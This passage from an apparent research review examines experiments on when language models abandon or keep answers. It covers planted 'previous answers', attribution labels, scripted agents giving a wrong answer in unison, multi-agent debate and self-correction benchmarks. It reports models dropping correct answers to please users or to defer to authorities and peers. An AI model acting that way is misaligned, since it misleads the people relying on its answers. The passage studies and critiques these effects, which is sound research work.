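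When Sonnet's turn contained the full derivation, it gave up the correct answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often when challenged than when not. When the turn contained only the value and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. The filler, which claimed that the model had checked its work, gave about a third as much protection as the derivation against the opposing view, and about three-quarters as much when the user rejected the answer. Much of the protection therefore came from length or the appearance of care.

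Judging by the replies, the derivation itself helped by saving Sonnet from redoing a calculation that it did badly when challenged. With the full calculation in view, Sonnet typically checked a few rounds and kept its answer. Without it, Sonnet started the calculation again and often abandoned it partway before switching answers. This explanation doesn't require Sonnet to be attached to its answer, and it would apply equally to someone else's derivation.

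A false derivation can likewise make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang changed one round of a derivation and carried the mistake through to a wrong final value. Compared with a bare wrong value, this derivation lowered Sonnet's corrections by 29.2 points when the user said that the answer was wrong and by 41.1 points when the user only asked whether it was sure. Sonnet still corrected the false derivation in 57 and 38 percent of those replies, respectively, while it abandoned a true one in only 6 and 4 percent. It was reading the steps at least some of the time, since in 39 percent of the replies that the researchers sampled, it identified the altered round or gave that round's true value, and all of those replies reached the right answer.

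The benefit of a true derivation was less consistent on new programs. For Sonnet, the estimates still suggested that the derivation protected the correct answer, but their intervals included zero. When the user disputed the correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it 45 to 50 percentage points more often with the derivation than with the bare value. But when the user stated the opposite view, it gave the answer up 12 points more often with the derivation.

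Reasoning also helped less where there was nothing to calculate. In Huang and Zhang's test of moral judgments, placing a model's own explanation above its verdict reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average across nine models. In the five models that the opinion affected noticeably when only the verdict was present, the reduction was 6.3 points. For the most part, filler of similar length reduced the effect nearly as much. The content of the explanations may have added so little because a moral explanation contains no calculation in which the model could find an error.

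### Hiding a bare answer from an agent

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied bare answers in a group discussion. (This is Ziang Ni; Xinyi Ni wrote the replay experiment.) A model completes a statement that depends on two linked facts, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, and the model completes the statement again. Ni and Zou used only statements the model had completed correctly the first time.

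In one version the model could see its first answer. A second version was identical except that "(answer submitted)" replaced that answer. In a third version the model had not answered before the others spoke. The table gives the share of statements on which the model adopted the group's wrong answer.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
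| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Xinyi Ni summarises this result by saying that hiding the answer "nearly doubles" how often an agent gives in, but that is true only of Qwen3.6-27B. The rate rose about elevenfold in Qwen3.5-4B, rose modestly in Gemma, and fell in Llama. Ni and Zou had preregistered other predictions and treat these comparisons as exploratory.

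As in the latitude task, hiding the first answer cannot show whether a model defends an answer because it is the model's own or because it appears in the text. When the first answer is hidden, the transcript contains the wrong answer three times and never contains the right one. A model that tends to repeat what it reads would accept the wrong answer more often for that reason alone.

Llama's result fits poorly with the ownership explanation. Llama was the only model that gave in more when it could see its first answer, yet its answer was the most clearly marked as its own. Ni and Zou used a chat format only for Llama, with its first answer in a proper assistant turn, while the other models continued a plain transcript as "Agent 1". Since the format and the model changed together, the reversal may have another cause, but seeing its own answer evidently does not make every model less likely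 to give in.

Ni and Zou also examined whether the models still represented the unstated link between the two facts (Spain, in the example). They translated internal activations into words and checked how often the link ranked among the 100 most likely tokens, compared with an unrelated place or institution. In models that had adopted the wrong answer, with the first answer hidden, the correct link still ranked there more often than the unrelated one, by 25 to 43 percentage points depending on the model. The models could work out part of the right answer from the question and still state the group's answer. Giving in is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge behind its first answer, although Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a fact without believing it.

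### Why the label mattered in one experiment and not the other

In the latitude task of Kumaran and colleagues, relabelling Gemma's visible answer letter as another model's removed the letter's whole advantage, but relabelling Qwen's worked answer made little difference. Ni's closest condition to the latitude task quotes only the answer letter, without reasoning. About a fifth of the outputs in that condition reached the 768-token limit before the model gave a final answer.

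Among the outputs that finished, a bare letter seemed to give more protection in the model's turn than when quoted. Against a bare wrong note, it gave 17.5 points of protection in the model's turn and 9.4 when quoted. Against a false argument, it gave 7.5 points in the model's turn and none when quoted. Both differences are in the direction expected from the latitude result. But depending on how the unfinished outputs would have ended, the effect of the quoted letter against a bare note could be anywhere from 42.5 points of protection to 11.8 points of harm, and Ni rightly draws no conclusion from it. A rerun with the 2,048-token limit that Ni used in another part of the study might show whether the label matters.

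The label should matter more when the answer is a bare letter than when it comes with a derivation. A model can judge a bare letter's reliability only by its stated source, but it can check a derivation itself. Suppose the model considers two options equally likely, and a derivation passes its check 90 percent of the time when the answer is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. A derivation that passes should then raise the model's confidence in that answer from 50 to 75 percent, whoever wrote it.

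The prompts also described the other source differently. Kumaran and colleagues said the other model's accuracy was unknown but gave a figure for the adviser's. Ni gave no accuracy for either and credited both the quoted answer and the advice to "another participant", which is fairer to the quoted answer because the model had no stated reason to trust one more than the other. In a separate experiment, Ni found that advice from a named authority caused more errors than the same advice from a participant, so Qwen does not ignore sources.

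The models and tasks also differed. Gemma 3 12B is older and smaller than Qwen and had to recall a city's latitude, while Qwen answered academic questions on which a few sentences of reasoning could help. With only one model per task, we can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

Finally, Gemma replied with only a letter, while Qwen reasoned before answering. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) provides indirect evidence that this difference matters. In the study, 12 open models were shown a wrong answer from seven other participants. The prompt placed these participants in either the model's own group or a different one, and the groups were sometimes as arbitrary as blue and green. When the models gave only an answer, they adopted the wrong one in 16.7 percent of trials with their own group and 7.6 percent with the other group. When they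 reasoned first, the rates were 8.1 and 5.6 percent, and neither differed reliably from the rate without group labels.

Reasoning lowered conformity overall, which could by itself narrow the gap between groups. But the ratio between the groups also fell, from about 2.2 to 1.4, so the labels seem to have lost some influence. These labels described the people disagreeing with the model, whereas Kumaran and Ni changed the apparent author of the answer being challenged. In the latitude task, o1-preview, which reasons before it replies, still kept a visible answer much more often than a hidden one. The answer's stated author stayed the same in that comparison, so it cannot show whether reasoning weakens the effect of attribution.

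## Telling a model that a planted position was its previous answer

In the latitude task and in Ni's replays, the model had actually given the answer that it later had to defend or abandon. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Baihui Wang and Bernard Koch told models that they had previously given answers that the models had never given and did not favour. Only one sentence in the prompt connected the model to the answer. By changing the source given in that sentence, the researchers could measure the effect of attribution without a real earlier answer affecting the result.

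### The planted position

The experiment used 78 moral dilemmas. In one, a hospital short of beds during a pandemic has to choose between a single young adult and a middle-aged parent of three. The model answers on a seven-point scale, from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). Wang and Koch first measured how much probability each of eight models gave to each position. They read this from the token probabilities for seven of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's token probabilities aren't available, so they asked it each question 20 times and counted the answers.

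They then asked the question again in a new conversation and added a line that gave a position other than the model's first choice as a previous answer. If the model favoured 5, the line might be "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Two other versions replaced "your" with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's". In every version the line was part of the user's message, and the model's turn contained no earlier reply. The model had to start its reply with a number and justify it afterwards, so it could not write out its reasoning before choosing.

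The model again counts as adopting the planted position if that position becomes more probable than its original first choice. Suppose the model began with 70 percent on 5 and 20 percent on 3, the planted position. If the added line changes these to 40 and 45 percent, the model has adopted 3, even though 3 is still far from certain. A change to 48 and 42 percent would not count as adoption, even though the probabilities moved almost as far.

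### Adoption under the three labels

The first three columns of figures show how often each model adopted the planted position. The last column shows how many of those positions it still favoured after reading a counterargument.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | "The user's previous answer" | "Another AI assistant's previous answer" | Still favoured after a counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
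| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 47% |

All eight models adopted the planted position more often when told it was their own previous answer than when told it was another AI's. No model adopted it more often when it was attributed to the user than to the model itself, so deference to the user cannot explain the pattern. For most models, the adoption rate for the user's answer fell between the other two rates, but Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 adopted the user's answer about as often as their own, and Qwen-3.7-Max adopted it about as often as another AI's.

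Wang and Koch classify the first three models in the table as older and the other five as newer. The gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was 31 to 74 percentage points for the older models and 5 to 27 points for the newer ones. They note that the smaller gaps fit with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but they did not test that explanation.

Age describes the difference poorly. Phi-4 is in the newer group even though it came out about a year before DeepSeek-V3.2. In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and Koch put Phi-4 with the older models.

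The models also received different planted positions. According to the paper's description of its prompts, the researchers planted only positions to which the model had originally given more than 0.01 percent probability. The trial counts imply that this rule left GPT-4o with about 2.3 of the six positions per dilemma, Phi-4 with 2.6, Qwen-2.5 with 3.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 5.4, but excluded none for the other four models. GPT-4o therefore received only positions that it had found at least slightly plausible, whereas GPT-5.4 also received ones that it had nearly ruled out.

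This could account for much of GPT-4o's high rate. If GPT-4o would never have adopted the excluded positions, its rate over all six would be about 35 percent instead of 91, which is lower than Qwen-3.7-Max's 41 percent. The same adjustment leaves DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 73 percent and Qwen-2.5 at about 63 percent, so the groups still differ. It also does not affect the comparison of labels within a model, because each model was given the same positions under all three labels.

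The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. A model that rarely adopts any planted position can show only a small gap in percentage points. In odds, the effect was the same for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.7-Max, which both had about 4.25 times the odds of adopting a position when told it was their own previous answer rather than another AI's. The label made much less difference to GPT-5.4 on either scale.

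The newer models adopted a planted position more often when asked to evaluate it than when told it was their previous answer. In a companion experiment, Wang and Koch replaced the line about a previous answer with an instruction to consider the planted position and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 then adopted the position 85 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when falsely told it was its previous answer. The other four newer models adopted it 53 to 97 percent of the time with the instruction and 18 to 42 percent with the false memory. In the three older models, the false memory had the stronger effect. Some of the newer models' replies may reflect confusion about the task, since a model told to evaluate position 3 might start its reply with a 3 to show which position it is discussing.

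### Testing the word "your"

The line about the model's own answer contains both an instruction to take note and the word "your". To separate their effects, Wang and Koch tested all four combinations on 20 of the dilemmas, using GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. The version with neither read "An earlier response to this question was: 3."

Across the four models combined, removing "your" significantly lowered adoption and adding it significantly raised adoption, in the statistical sense. Removing "Note that" while keeping "your" made no significant difference. The effect therefore seems to come from attributing the answer to the model rather than from drawing attention to it.

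The pooled result combines models that behaved very differently. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted 32.5 percent of positions with both elements, 35.8 percent with "your" alone and 10.0 percent with neither. GPT-5.4 adopted 12.5 percent with both and 5.0 percent with neither, while GPT-5.4-mini adopted slightly more with neither (23.3 percent) than with both (19.2 percent). Wang and Koch describe GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini as flat across the four versions, so the evidence that "your" matters comes from the other two models.

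GPT-4o appeared to adopt most planted positions only when the wording included both "Note that" and "your". It adopted 80.6 percent of positions with both, 24.2 percent with "your" alone, 13.3 percent with "Note that" alone and 10.8 percent with neither. But the 80.6 percent figure comes from only 31 earlier trials. The version with neither had 120 trials, enough for all six positions on each of the 20 dilemmas, and the rates for the other two versions are also consistent with 120 trials each.

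The 31 trials with both elements used only positions that GPT-4o had found somewhat plausible, which probably made its adoption rate too high for a fair comparison. GPT-4o adopted 25 of those 31 positions. If it would have rejected the other 89, its rate over 120 trials would be about 21 percent, close to the 24 percent for "your" alone. In that case, adding "Note that" would have no effect, and GPT-4o would resemble Qwen-3.7-Max.

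### What remains after a counterargument

To test whether a model would defend a position it had adopted because of the label, Wang and Koch followed each trial with a second one that added an argument for the model's original first choice. Seven models still favoured 26 to 47 percent of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 still favoured 86 percent.

Wang and Koch found no significant difference between the labels in how often a model kept the positions it had adopted, for any model with enough adopted positions to compare. GPT-4o kept about 24 percent under each of the three labels, with the rates within one point of each other. Wang and Koch conclude that attribution affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

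However, the second trial was a separate conversation that left out the reply in which the model had adopted and justified the planted position. It repeated the dilemma and the planted position, then added the counterargument. The paper describes the model as defending a position because it committed to it a round earlier, but the model had no access to that round.

It is also unclear whether the second prompt kept the three labels. The main text describes it as repeating the line from the first trial, but the list of prompts describes this stage as identical for all three labels and gives an example that uses "your". If the second prompt always used "your", the experiment could not have shown whether the label affects persistence.

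Even if the labels did stay in place, they had already determined which trials counted. Judging by the trial counts, GPT-4o adopted 132 of 145 positions when they were labeled as its own previous answers, but only 25 of the same 145 when they were labeled as another AI's. Those 25 were probably the easiest to accept, since the weaker label was enough. The 132 include many positions that GPT-4o adopted only under the stronger label and might have dropped more readily.

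This selection could hide a real effect of ownership. Suppose the 25 easy positions persist 50 percent of the time when labelled as GPT-4o's own and 24 percent of the time when labelled as another AI's. If the other 107 positions in the larger group persist 18 percent of the time, the overall rate for GPT-4o's own answers is also 24 percent. The two labels would appear to have the same effect, even though labelling the easy positions as GPT-4o's own roughly doubled their persistence.

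The group of 25 is also too small to show that the rates are equal. If GPT-4o kept 6 of the 25, the 95 percent interval runs from about 11 to 43 percent.

A better comparison would include every planted position, whether or not the model first adopted it. Wang and Koch could make this comparison because they ran the second trial on all of them. The published rates suggest that the label affects the final outcome. GPT-4o adopted and kept about 22 of every 100 planted positions when they were labelled as its own, 11 when labelled as the user's and 4 when labelled as another AI's. This difference comes entirely from adoption, but the counterargument does not undermine it.

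The counterargument also had an advantage because it always supported the view the model had favoured from the start. Huang and Zhang show how strong that advantage can be by replaying moral verdicts that a model had given in only a minority of its answers to the same question. When a user then argued for the model's usual verdict, nine of ten models returned to it 33 to 77 percentage points more often than they did without the user's comment. Two GPT-5.6 models dropped about 39 percent of their unusual verdicts even when the user agreed with those verdicts.

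The model may therefore have abandoned some of the planted positions in Wang and Koch's experiment simply because it preferred another answer. Arguing for a third position that the model also hadn't favoured would better show how firmly it held the planted one.

### False evidence or a wish to be consistent

The latitude task did not show whether a model treats its earlier answer as evidence or just tends to stay consistent with it. Telling a model that a planted position was its previous answer cannot settle this either, because both explanations predict that the model will adopt the position more often when the prompt calls it "your" answer.

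The evidence explanation requires only that the model trust its own earlier answers more than another source's, not that it care about consistency. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 60 percent and the planted position 20 percent. It then reads that some source chose the planted position. By Bayes' rule, it should switch only if the source would be more than three times as likely to choose that position if it were the better answer than if the model's first choice were. If the model puts this ratio at four for its own earlier answers and two for another AI's, it will switch when the position is attributed to itself but not when it is attributed to the other AI.

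Other experiments confirm that a source's apparent credibility affects models' answers. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, and an apparently credible outside source influenced them far more than the user's own belief. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that identical earlier answers shifted models' judgments much more when the prompt attributed them to human experts than to friends or other language models. The ordering in Wang and Koch's experiment could likewise reflect how reliable each source seems on a moral question.

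Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence on the answers in both cases. A similar test with planted previous answers could show whether models stick to them to look consistent to the user, but it would not rule out a tendency that does not depend on an audience.

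Many models in *Aligning to Illusions* rejected a false report of their own choice, but they could check it against their real earlier reply. Wang and Koch's models had no such record. The contrast does not favour either explanation, because the real reply is both better evidence of what the model said and what a consistent model would stick to.

Telling the model that a coin toss produced the earlier answer would help separate the two explanations here, as it would in the latitude task. Adding a condition that attributes the answer to a human expert would help too. If models adopted the expert's answer more often than one attributed to them, they might be treating "your previous answer" as just one credible source among others.

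Neither test would show whether a model defends an answer that it really gave. Satla and Nagaraj propose an experiment to test this. A model would produce an answer or a plan and then receive verified evidence against it. In a comparison condition, the model would be given the same history instead of generating it. If the model revised its own answer less than the supplied one, the difference would come from having generated it.

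### Questions with a correct answer

A model has little basis for rejecting a planted position on a dilemma, because even if it strongly prefers one option, it can't prove the other wrong by calculation. Wang and Koch found that models move less towards a view the further it is from their own, and that this pattern mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions. They did not vary who had supposedly given an answer to those questions, so this check cannot show whether the effect of attribution would also disappear.

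Satla and Nagaraj come closer to the missing test. They found that such labels made little difference to how often models corrected wrong answers to reasoning questions. The 18 model versions in their main group included GPT-4o, which had the largest gap on the moral dilemmas. This suggests that the kind of question matters, although the group average could hide an effect in one model.

The models also received correct answers under the same labels. The main group ended on the correct answer slightly more often when it was labelled as the model's own than when it was labelled as another assistant's, as expected if models defend their own answers more. The difference was 1.46 percentage points (95 percent interval from 0.40 to 2.71). In two other groups, the differences were 2.15 and 0.42 points, and both intervals included zero.

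Most of the main group's difference seems to come from distrust of the other assistant. Attributing the answer to the other assistant lowered the rate by 1.20 points compared with not disclosing its source, while attributing it to the model itself raised the rate by only 0.26 points, with an interval that included zero.

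## Attributing the challenge to the model

The experiments so far put the label "yours" on an answer that the model could keep or adopt. If a model gives extra weight to anything attributed to it, the same label should also strengthen an argument against its current answer. If the model only favors its current answer, it should not matter who the argument is attributed to.

### The model's own argument against its answer

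Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested this with seven models and 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They first told each model to write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options, without hedges such as "however" and "although". In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the next user message presented one of these arguments as reasoning for another choice and asked again for the correct answer. Each argument had two versions, one with no source and one with a note that the model had produced the reasoning "in a separate earlier session when you were asked the same question".

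| Model | Gave up a correct answer, argument without a source | Same, argument labelled as the model's own | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

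The label raised the rate in every model, by 7.1 points on average. The two smallest Qwen models account for much of that average, and the other five models average 3.2 points. Nikeghbal and colleagues note that models near the top or bottom of the scale changed least. That fits Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up nearly every answer even without the label, but it can't explain the difference between Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.1. Both started at about 23 percent, and the label added 0.9 points to one and 7.0 to the other.

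The length of the argument made little difference on average. Without the label, one-sentence arguments overturned 48.4 percent of correct answers and ten-sentence arguments 50.2 percent, although the two smallest Qwen models gave in to the long ones about ten points more often. The subject mattered far more. Models gave up 20.9 percent of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent in moral disputes. These two figures combine arguments with and without the label, so they don't show whether the label also matters more in subjects where a model has no calculation to check.

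### What the note adds besides "you"

The experiment did not test crediting the argument to someone else. When the argument had no stated source, it appeared in the user's message, so a model could take it for the user's view or for text of unknown origin. The note removes that uncertainty by telling the model that someone faced the same question and reached a different answer. A note saying that another model had produced the reasoning in the same circumstances would give the same information without attributing the argument to the model being tested. If that note also raised the rate by 7 points, the word "you" would not explain any of the increase.

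The note is also misleading about where the argument came from. The model wrote it because the researchers told it to defend a wrong option, but the note suggests that the model chose that option when it tried to answer the question. A model that takes the note as true has evidence that its answers to this question vary, which is a reason to doubt its current answer even if it doesn't favor its own earlier text.

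Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in option A over option B, and an argument for B is twice as likely to look this convincing if B is right as it is if A is right. The odds on A fall from 7:3 to 7:6, or 54 percent, so the model should keep A. If it also treats its supposed earlier answer of B as a separate report that is right 60 percent of the time, the odds fall to 7:9, or 44 percent. It should then switch to B, as it should if the report came from an equally reliable stranger.

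A truthful note that the model was instructed to write the argument could separate the effect of ownership from the effect of evidence. The text would still be the model's own, but it would no longer indicate what the model had believed. Any extra changes of answer under that note would be much better evidence of an ownership effect.

### Arguments the model really wrote

Nikeghbal and colleagues also tested actual authorship, without any label. They gave each model ten-sentence arguments written by the other six. Models gave up 50.2 percent of their correct answers when they read their own arguments and 48.6 percent when they read the others'. Some models showed larger differences, in both directions. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 10.2 points less often to other models' arguments than to its own, while Llama-3.3-70B gave in 4.0 points more often.

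Familiar phrasing therefore doesn't seem to persuade a model much on average, which suggests that the effect of the note depends on the stated source. But the arguments also differed in quality. When the researchers picked the most effective argument for each question, GPT-5.1 had written 24.4 percent of them, more than any other model. GPT-5.1 gave in more to its own arguments (21.3 percent) than to other models' (15.5 percent), perhaps simply because its own were better.

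*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a much larger effect of actual authorship for one model. It tested how often models could persuade models acting as judges to change their verdicts. In most conditions, Claude Opus changed the verdicts of judges from its own model family 15 to 57 points more often than those of other judges. GPT-5.4 had a smaller and inconsistent advantage, and on one dataset it persuaded itself 19 points less often than it persuaded other judges. This comparison can't isolate authorship, because Claude Opus may have been easier to persuade in general. That would require knowing how much more often Claude Opus gave in to its own arguments than to those of other persuaders.

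### Other names also move answers

Naming almost any source can change how a model responds to a challenge. Ni tested this on 300 questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Without advice, the model got 0.9 percent of them wrong. When a confident note just after the options gave a wrong answer, the error rate was 17.8 percent if the note was attributed to "another participant", 45.7 percent if to a named professor, and 49.9 percent if to the organiser of the session.

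Signing the note with an authority's name instead of another participant's raised the error rate by about 10 points, averaged over several positions and degrees of certainty. When the note also contained a false argument, the increase was about 25 points. Which of the two authorities signed the note changed the error rate by less than two points.

The size of this effect depends on the wording. Naming the organiser raised the error by 4.9 points over a bare note with independently written prompts, and by 10.9 points with the original prompts on the same questions and option order. With the new prompts, so many outputs ended without an answer that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

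Prompts that name different sources can also differ slightly in other wording. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) note that the student in their prompts "guessed" the wrong option, while other sources "chose" it. They therefore compare whole prompts and don't claim to isolate the effect of the source.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested claims attributed to both the model and the user. The study gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, along with claims worded in 21 ways. When the wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, accuracy was 29 points lower than with no claim. No other wording lowered it by more than 16 points.

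One of the weaker wordings kept "we think" but asked what "you" think. The two prompts contain the same claim, so at least 13 of the 29 points must come from the change in the question. A model asked what "we" think could reasonably just repeat the view it has been told "we" hold, and Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may change the task.

They also found that a wrong answer credited to ChatGPT did less damage than one credited to the most persuasive sources. This would make the control missing from Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret, because a gap between "you" and "another model" could come partly from distrust of other AI systems, as it seemed to in Satla and Nagaraj's results.

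### How much it matters that the user says it

The user is the most common source of a challenge. Shapira and colleagues found that the models they tested followed credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, far more than the user's belief. They also compared the user with someone who had no credentials, attributing the same false claim to each and testing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two Claude models. The claim always named the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible.

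The models followed "I believe the answer is B" more often than "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B". They seem to give an answer some extra weight when it is the user's own, although part of the gap could arise because a user who passes on someone else's answer hasn't endorsed it. Lookup tools were particularly influential, and most models followed a tool's answer nearly as often when the user reported it as when the tool returned it directly.

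In a further test, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer in the same prompt. The researchers swapped the two answers so that neither always had the more tempting one. When a model changed its answer, it switched to the more credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

None of these prompts attributed the false claim to the model itself. On the moral dilemmas in *Beyond Sycophancy*, models adopted a planted position at least as often when it was attributed to them as when it was attributed to the user. But it is unclear whether attributing a claim to the model would influence its answer to a factual question more or less than attributing the claim to an expert or a textbook.

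Deference to users and deference to other sources appear to be partly separate inside language models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a "verified source" with a user who claimed to be an expert, both backing the same wrong answer. They measured the average change each caused in the model's internal activations, then removed that pattern. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with the source by 69.6 points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern lowered agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6.

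Shapira and colleagues found that deference to users and deference to credible sources also share components. In two small open models, they chose 1,000 weights using only examples of giving in to users, then set those weights to zero. This made the models give in to users less, but also made them less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers chose weights using examples with credible sources instead, about a third were the same as in the first set.

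The two results are compatible if a model uses one mechanism for all endorsements and a smaller one that depends on who gives the endorsement. Kumar and Chopra tentatively suggest this interpretation. Neither study included a claim attributed to the model, so it is unknown whether a separate mechanism handles such claims.

### Debates between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote then decides the result. Each model therefore has to weigh its own answer against the others'. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran such debates between five copies of the same model, with each copy seeing one other copy's answer. The standard prompt called the model's previous answer "your most recent opinion" and presented the peer's as the opinion of another agent. An anonymous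 version labeled them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

Choi and colleagues describe the revision as an identity-weighted update. The agent starts with a positive number for each option, and its probability of giving an option is that option's number divided by the total. After a disagreement, the agent adds one weight to its own previous answer and another to the peer's:

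probability of keeping its own answer = (*b*ₒ + *w*ₒ) / *T*

probability of taking the peer's answer = (*b*ₚ + *w*ₚ) / *T*

Here *b*ₒ and *b*ₚ are the starting numbers for the agent's own answer and the peer's, *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ are the added weights, and *T* is the total over all options after the update. The second probability minus the first measures how strongly the agent leans towards its peer. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the part of this lean that disappears when the answers are anonymous:

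coefficient = lean with labels − lean without labels = (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ) / *T*

Suppose an agent starts with 3 for its own answer and 2 for the peer's. With labels, it adds 1 to its own and 3 to the peer's, which gives 4 and 5. It then takes the peer's answer with probability 5/9 and keeps its own with probability 4/9, a lean of 0.11. Without labels, it adds 2 to each, which gives 5 and 4 and a lean of −0.11. The coefficient is 0.11 − (−0.11), or 0.22, which equals (3 − 1)/9. It is positive when the labels favour the peer and negative when they favour the agent itself.

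| Model | Hard science (GPQA) | Medicine (MMLU) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels shifted choices toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 cases. The largest coefficient came from Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it chose the peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 percent. Without labels, the rates were 51.2 and 48.8 percent.

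Some of the smaller coefficients may be noise. The agents are copies of one model, so without labels an agent has no basis for telling its own answer from its peer's, and its lean should average zero. The measured leans ranged from −0.157 to 0.111, which roughly indicates the chance variation. Eleven coefficients are larger than 0.157, and all of them favour the peer. The two negative coefficients, both from Mistral-7B, fall within the range of the noise.

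The coefficient also captures more than identity. The standard prompt always put the model's own answer first and the peer's last, then told the model to consider "these agents' opinions" and update its response. In that prompt, "these agents" most naturally refers to the peer alone, whereas in the anonymous version it covers the sources of both answers. Some of the preference for the peer could therefore come from the order of the answers or the wording of the instruction. Choi and colleagues could check this by swapping the labels, so that the peer's answer appears as the model's own.

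Whatever its cause, the preference did harm in some cases. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, agents gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one 64.3 percent less often, but corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one only 14.9 percent less often. Even so, accuracy across the benchmarks stayed about the same.

### Why following peers does not rule out an ownership effect

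The debate results contradict the idea that a model always prefers its own answer to someone else's, but its own name may still add some weight. Suppose an earlier answer has a weight of 1 under a stranger's name and 2 under the model's own, while a new objection has a weight of 3. The model will keep the earlier answer more often under its own name, but the objection will still outweigh it. Gemma 3 12B behaved roughly like this in the latitude task of Kumaran and colleagues. It kept its own answer more often when the answer was visible than when it was hidden, but it gave too much weight to contradiction when the answer was hidden.

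The results of Nikeghbal and colleagues rule out a different simple account, in which a model favors only the answer it has just given. The model abandoned that answer more often when the challenge carried its own name. A tendency to be consistent doesn't clearly predict this result or the opposite one, because the model can't agree with both answers presented as its own.

A better test would vary the source of the first answer and the source of the challenge separately, and describe all the sources as equally accurate. If a model gives more weight to any statement attributed to it, it should keep the answer most often when only the answer is attributed to it, and least often when only the challenge is. If models respond only to how reliable a source seems, changing the attributions should make no difference. The test would need answers without reasoning as well as answers with it, since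 Ni's replays showed little difference between own and quoted solutions when the model could read the reasoning.

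## The same error in the model's turn and in the user's turn

In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui puts the same error in either the model's turn or the user's turn, changing nothing else, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. Nobody objects to the answer, and no sentence names its author.

### Two places for one error

The model continues the reply that contains the error when the error is in its own turn, but starts a new reply when the error is in the user's turn. Neither version includes an instruction to check anything.

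The errors come from three datasets. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3 or C as the letter after A. The next has 1,313 school mathematics problems, for which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into a worked solution and carried it through to a wrong result. The hardest has 448 solutions containing real mistakes by a language model other than the one being tested.

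Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply reached the right answer. In a sample of 238 replies, Gemini and two other judge models all agreed on 95 percent.

### The blind spot as a ratio

The self-correction blind spot compares the two accuracies:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

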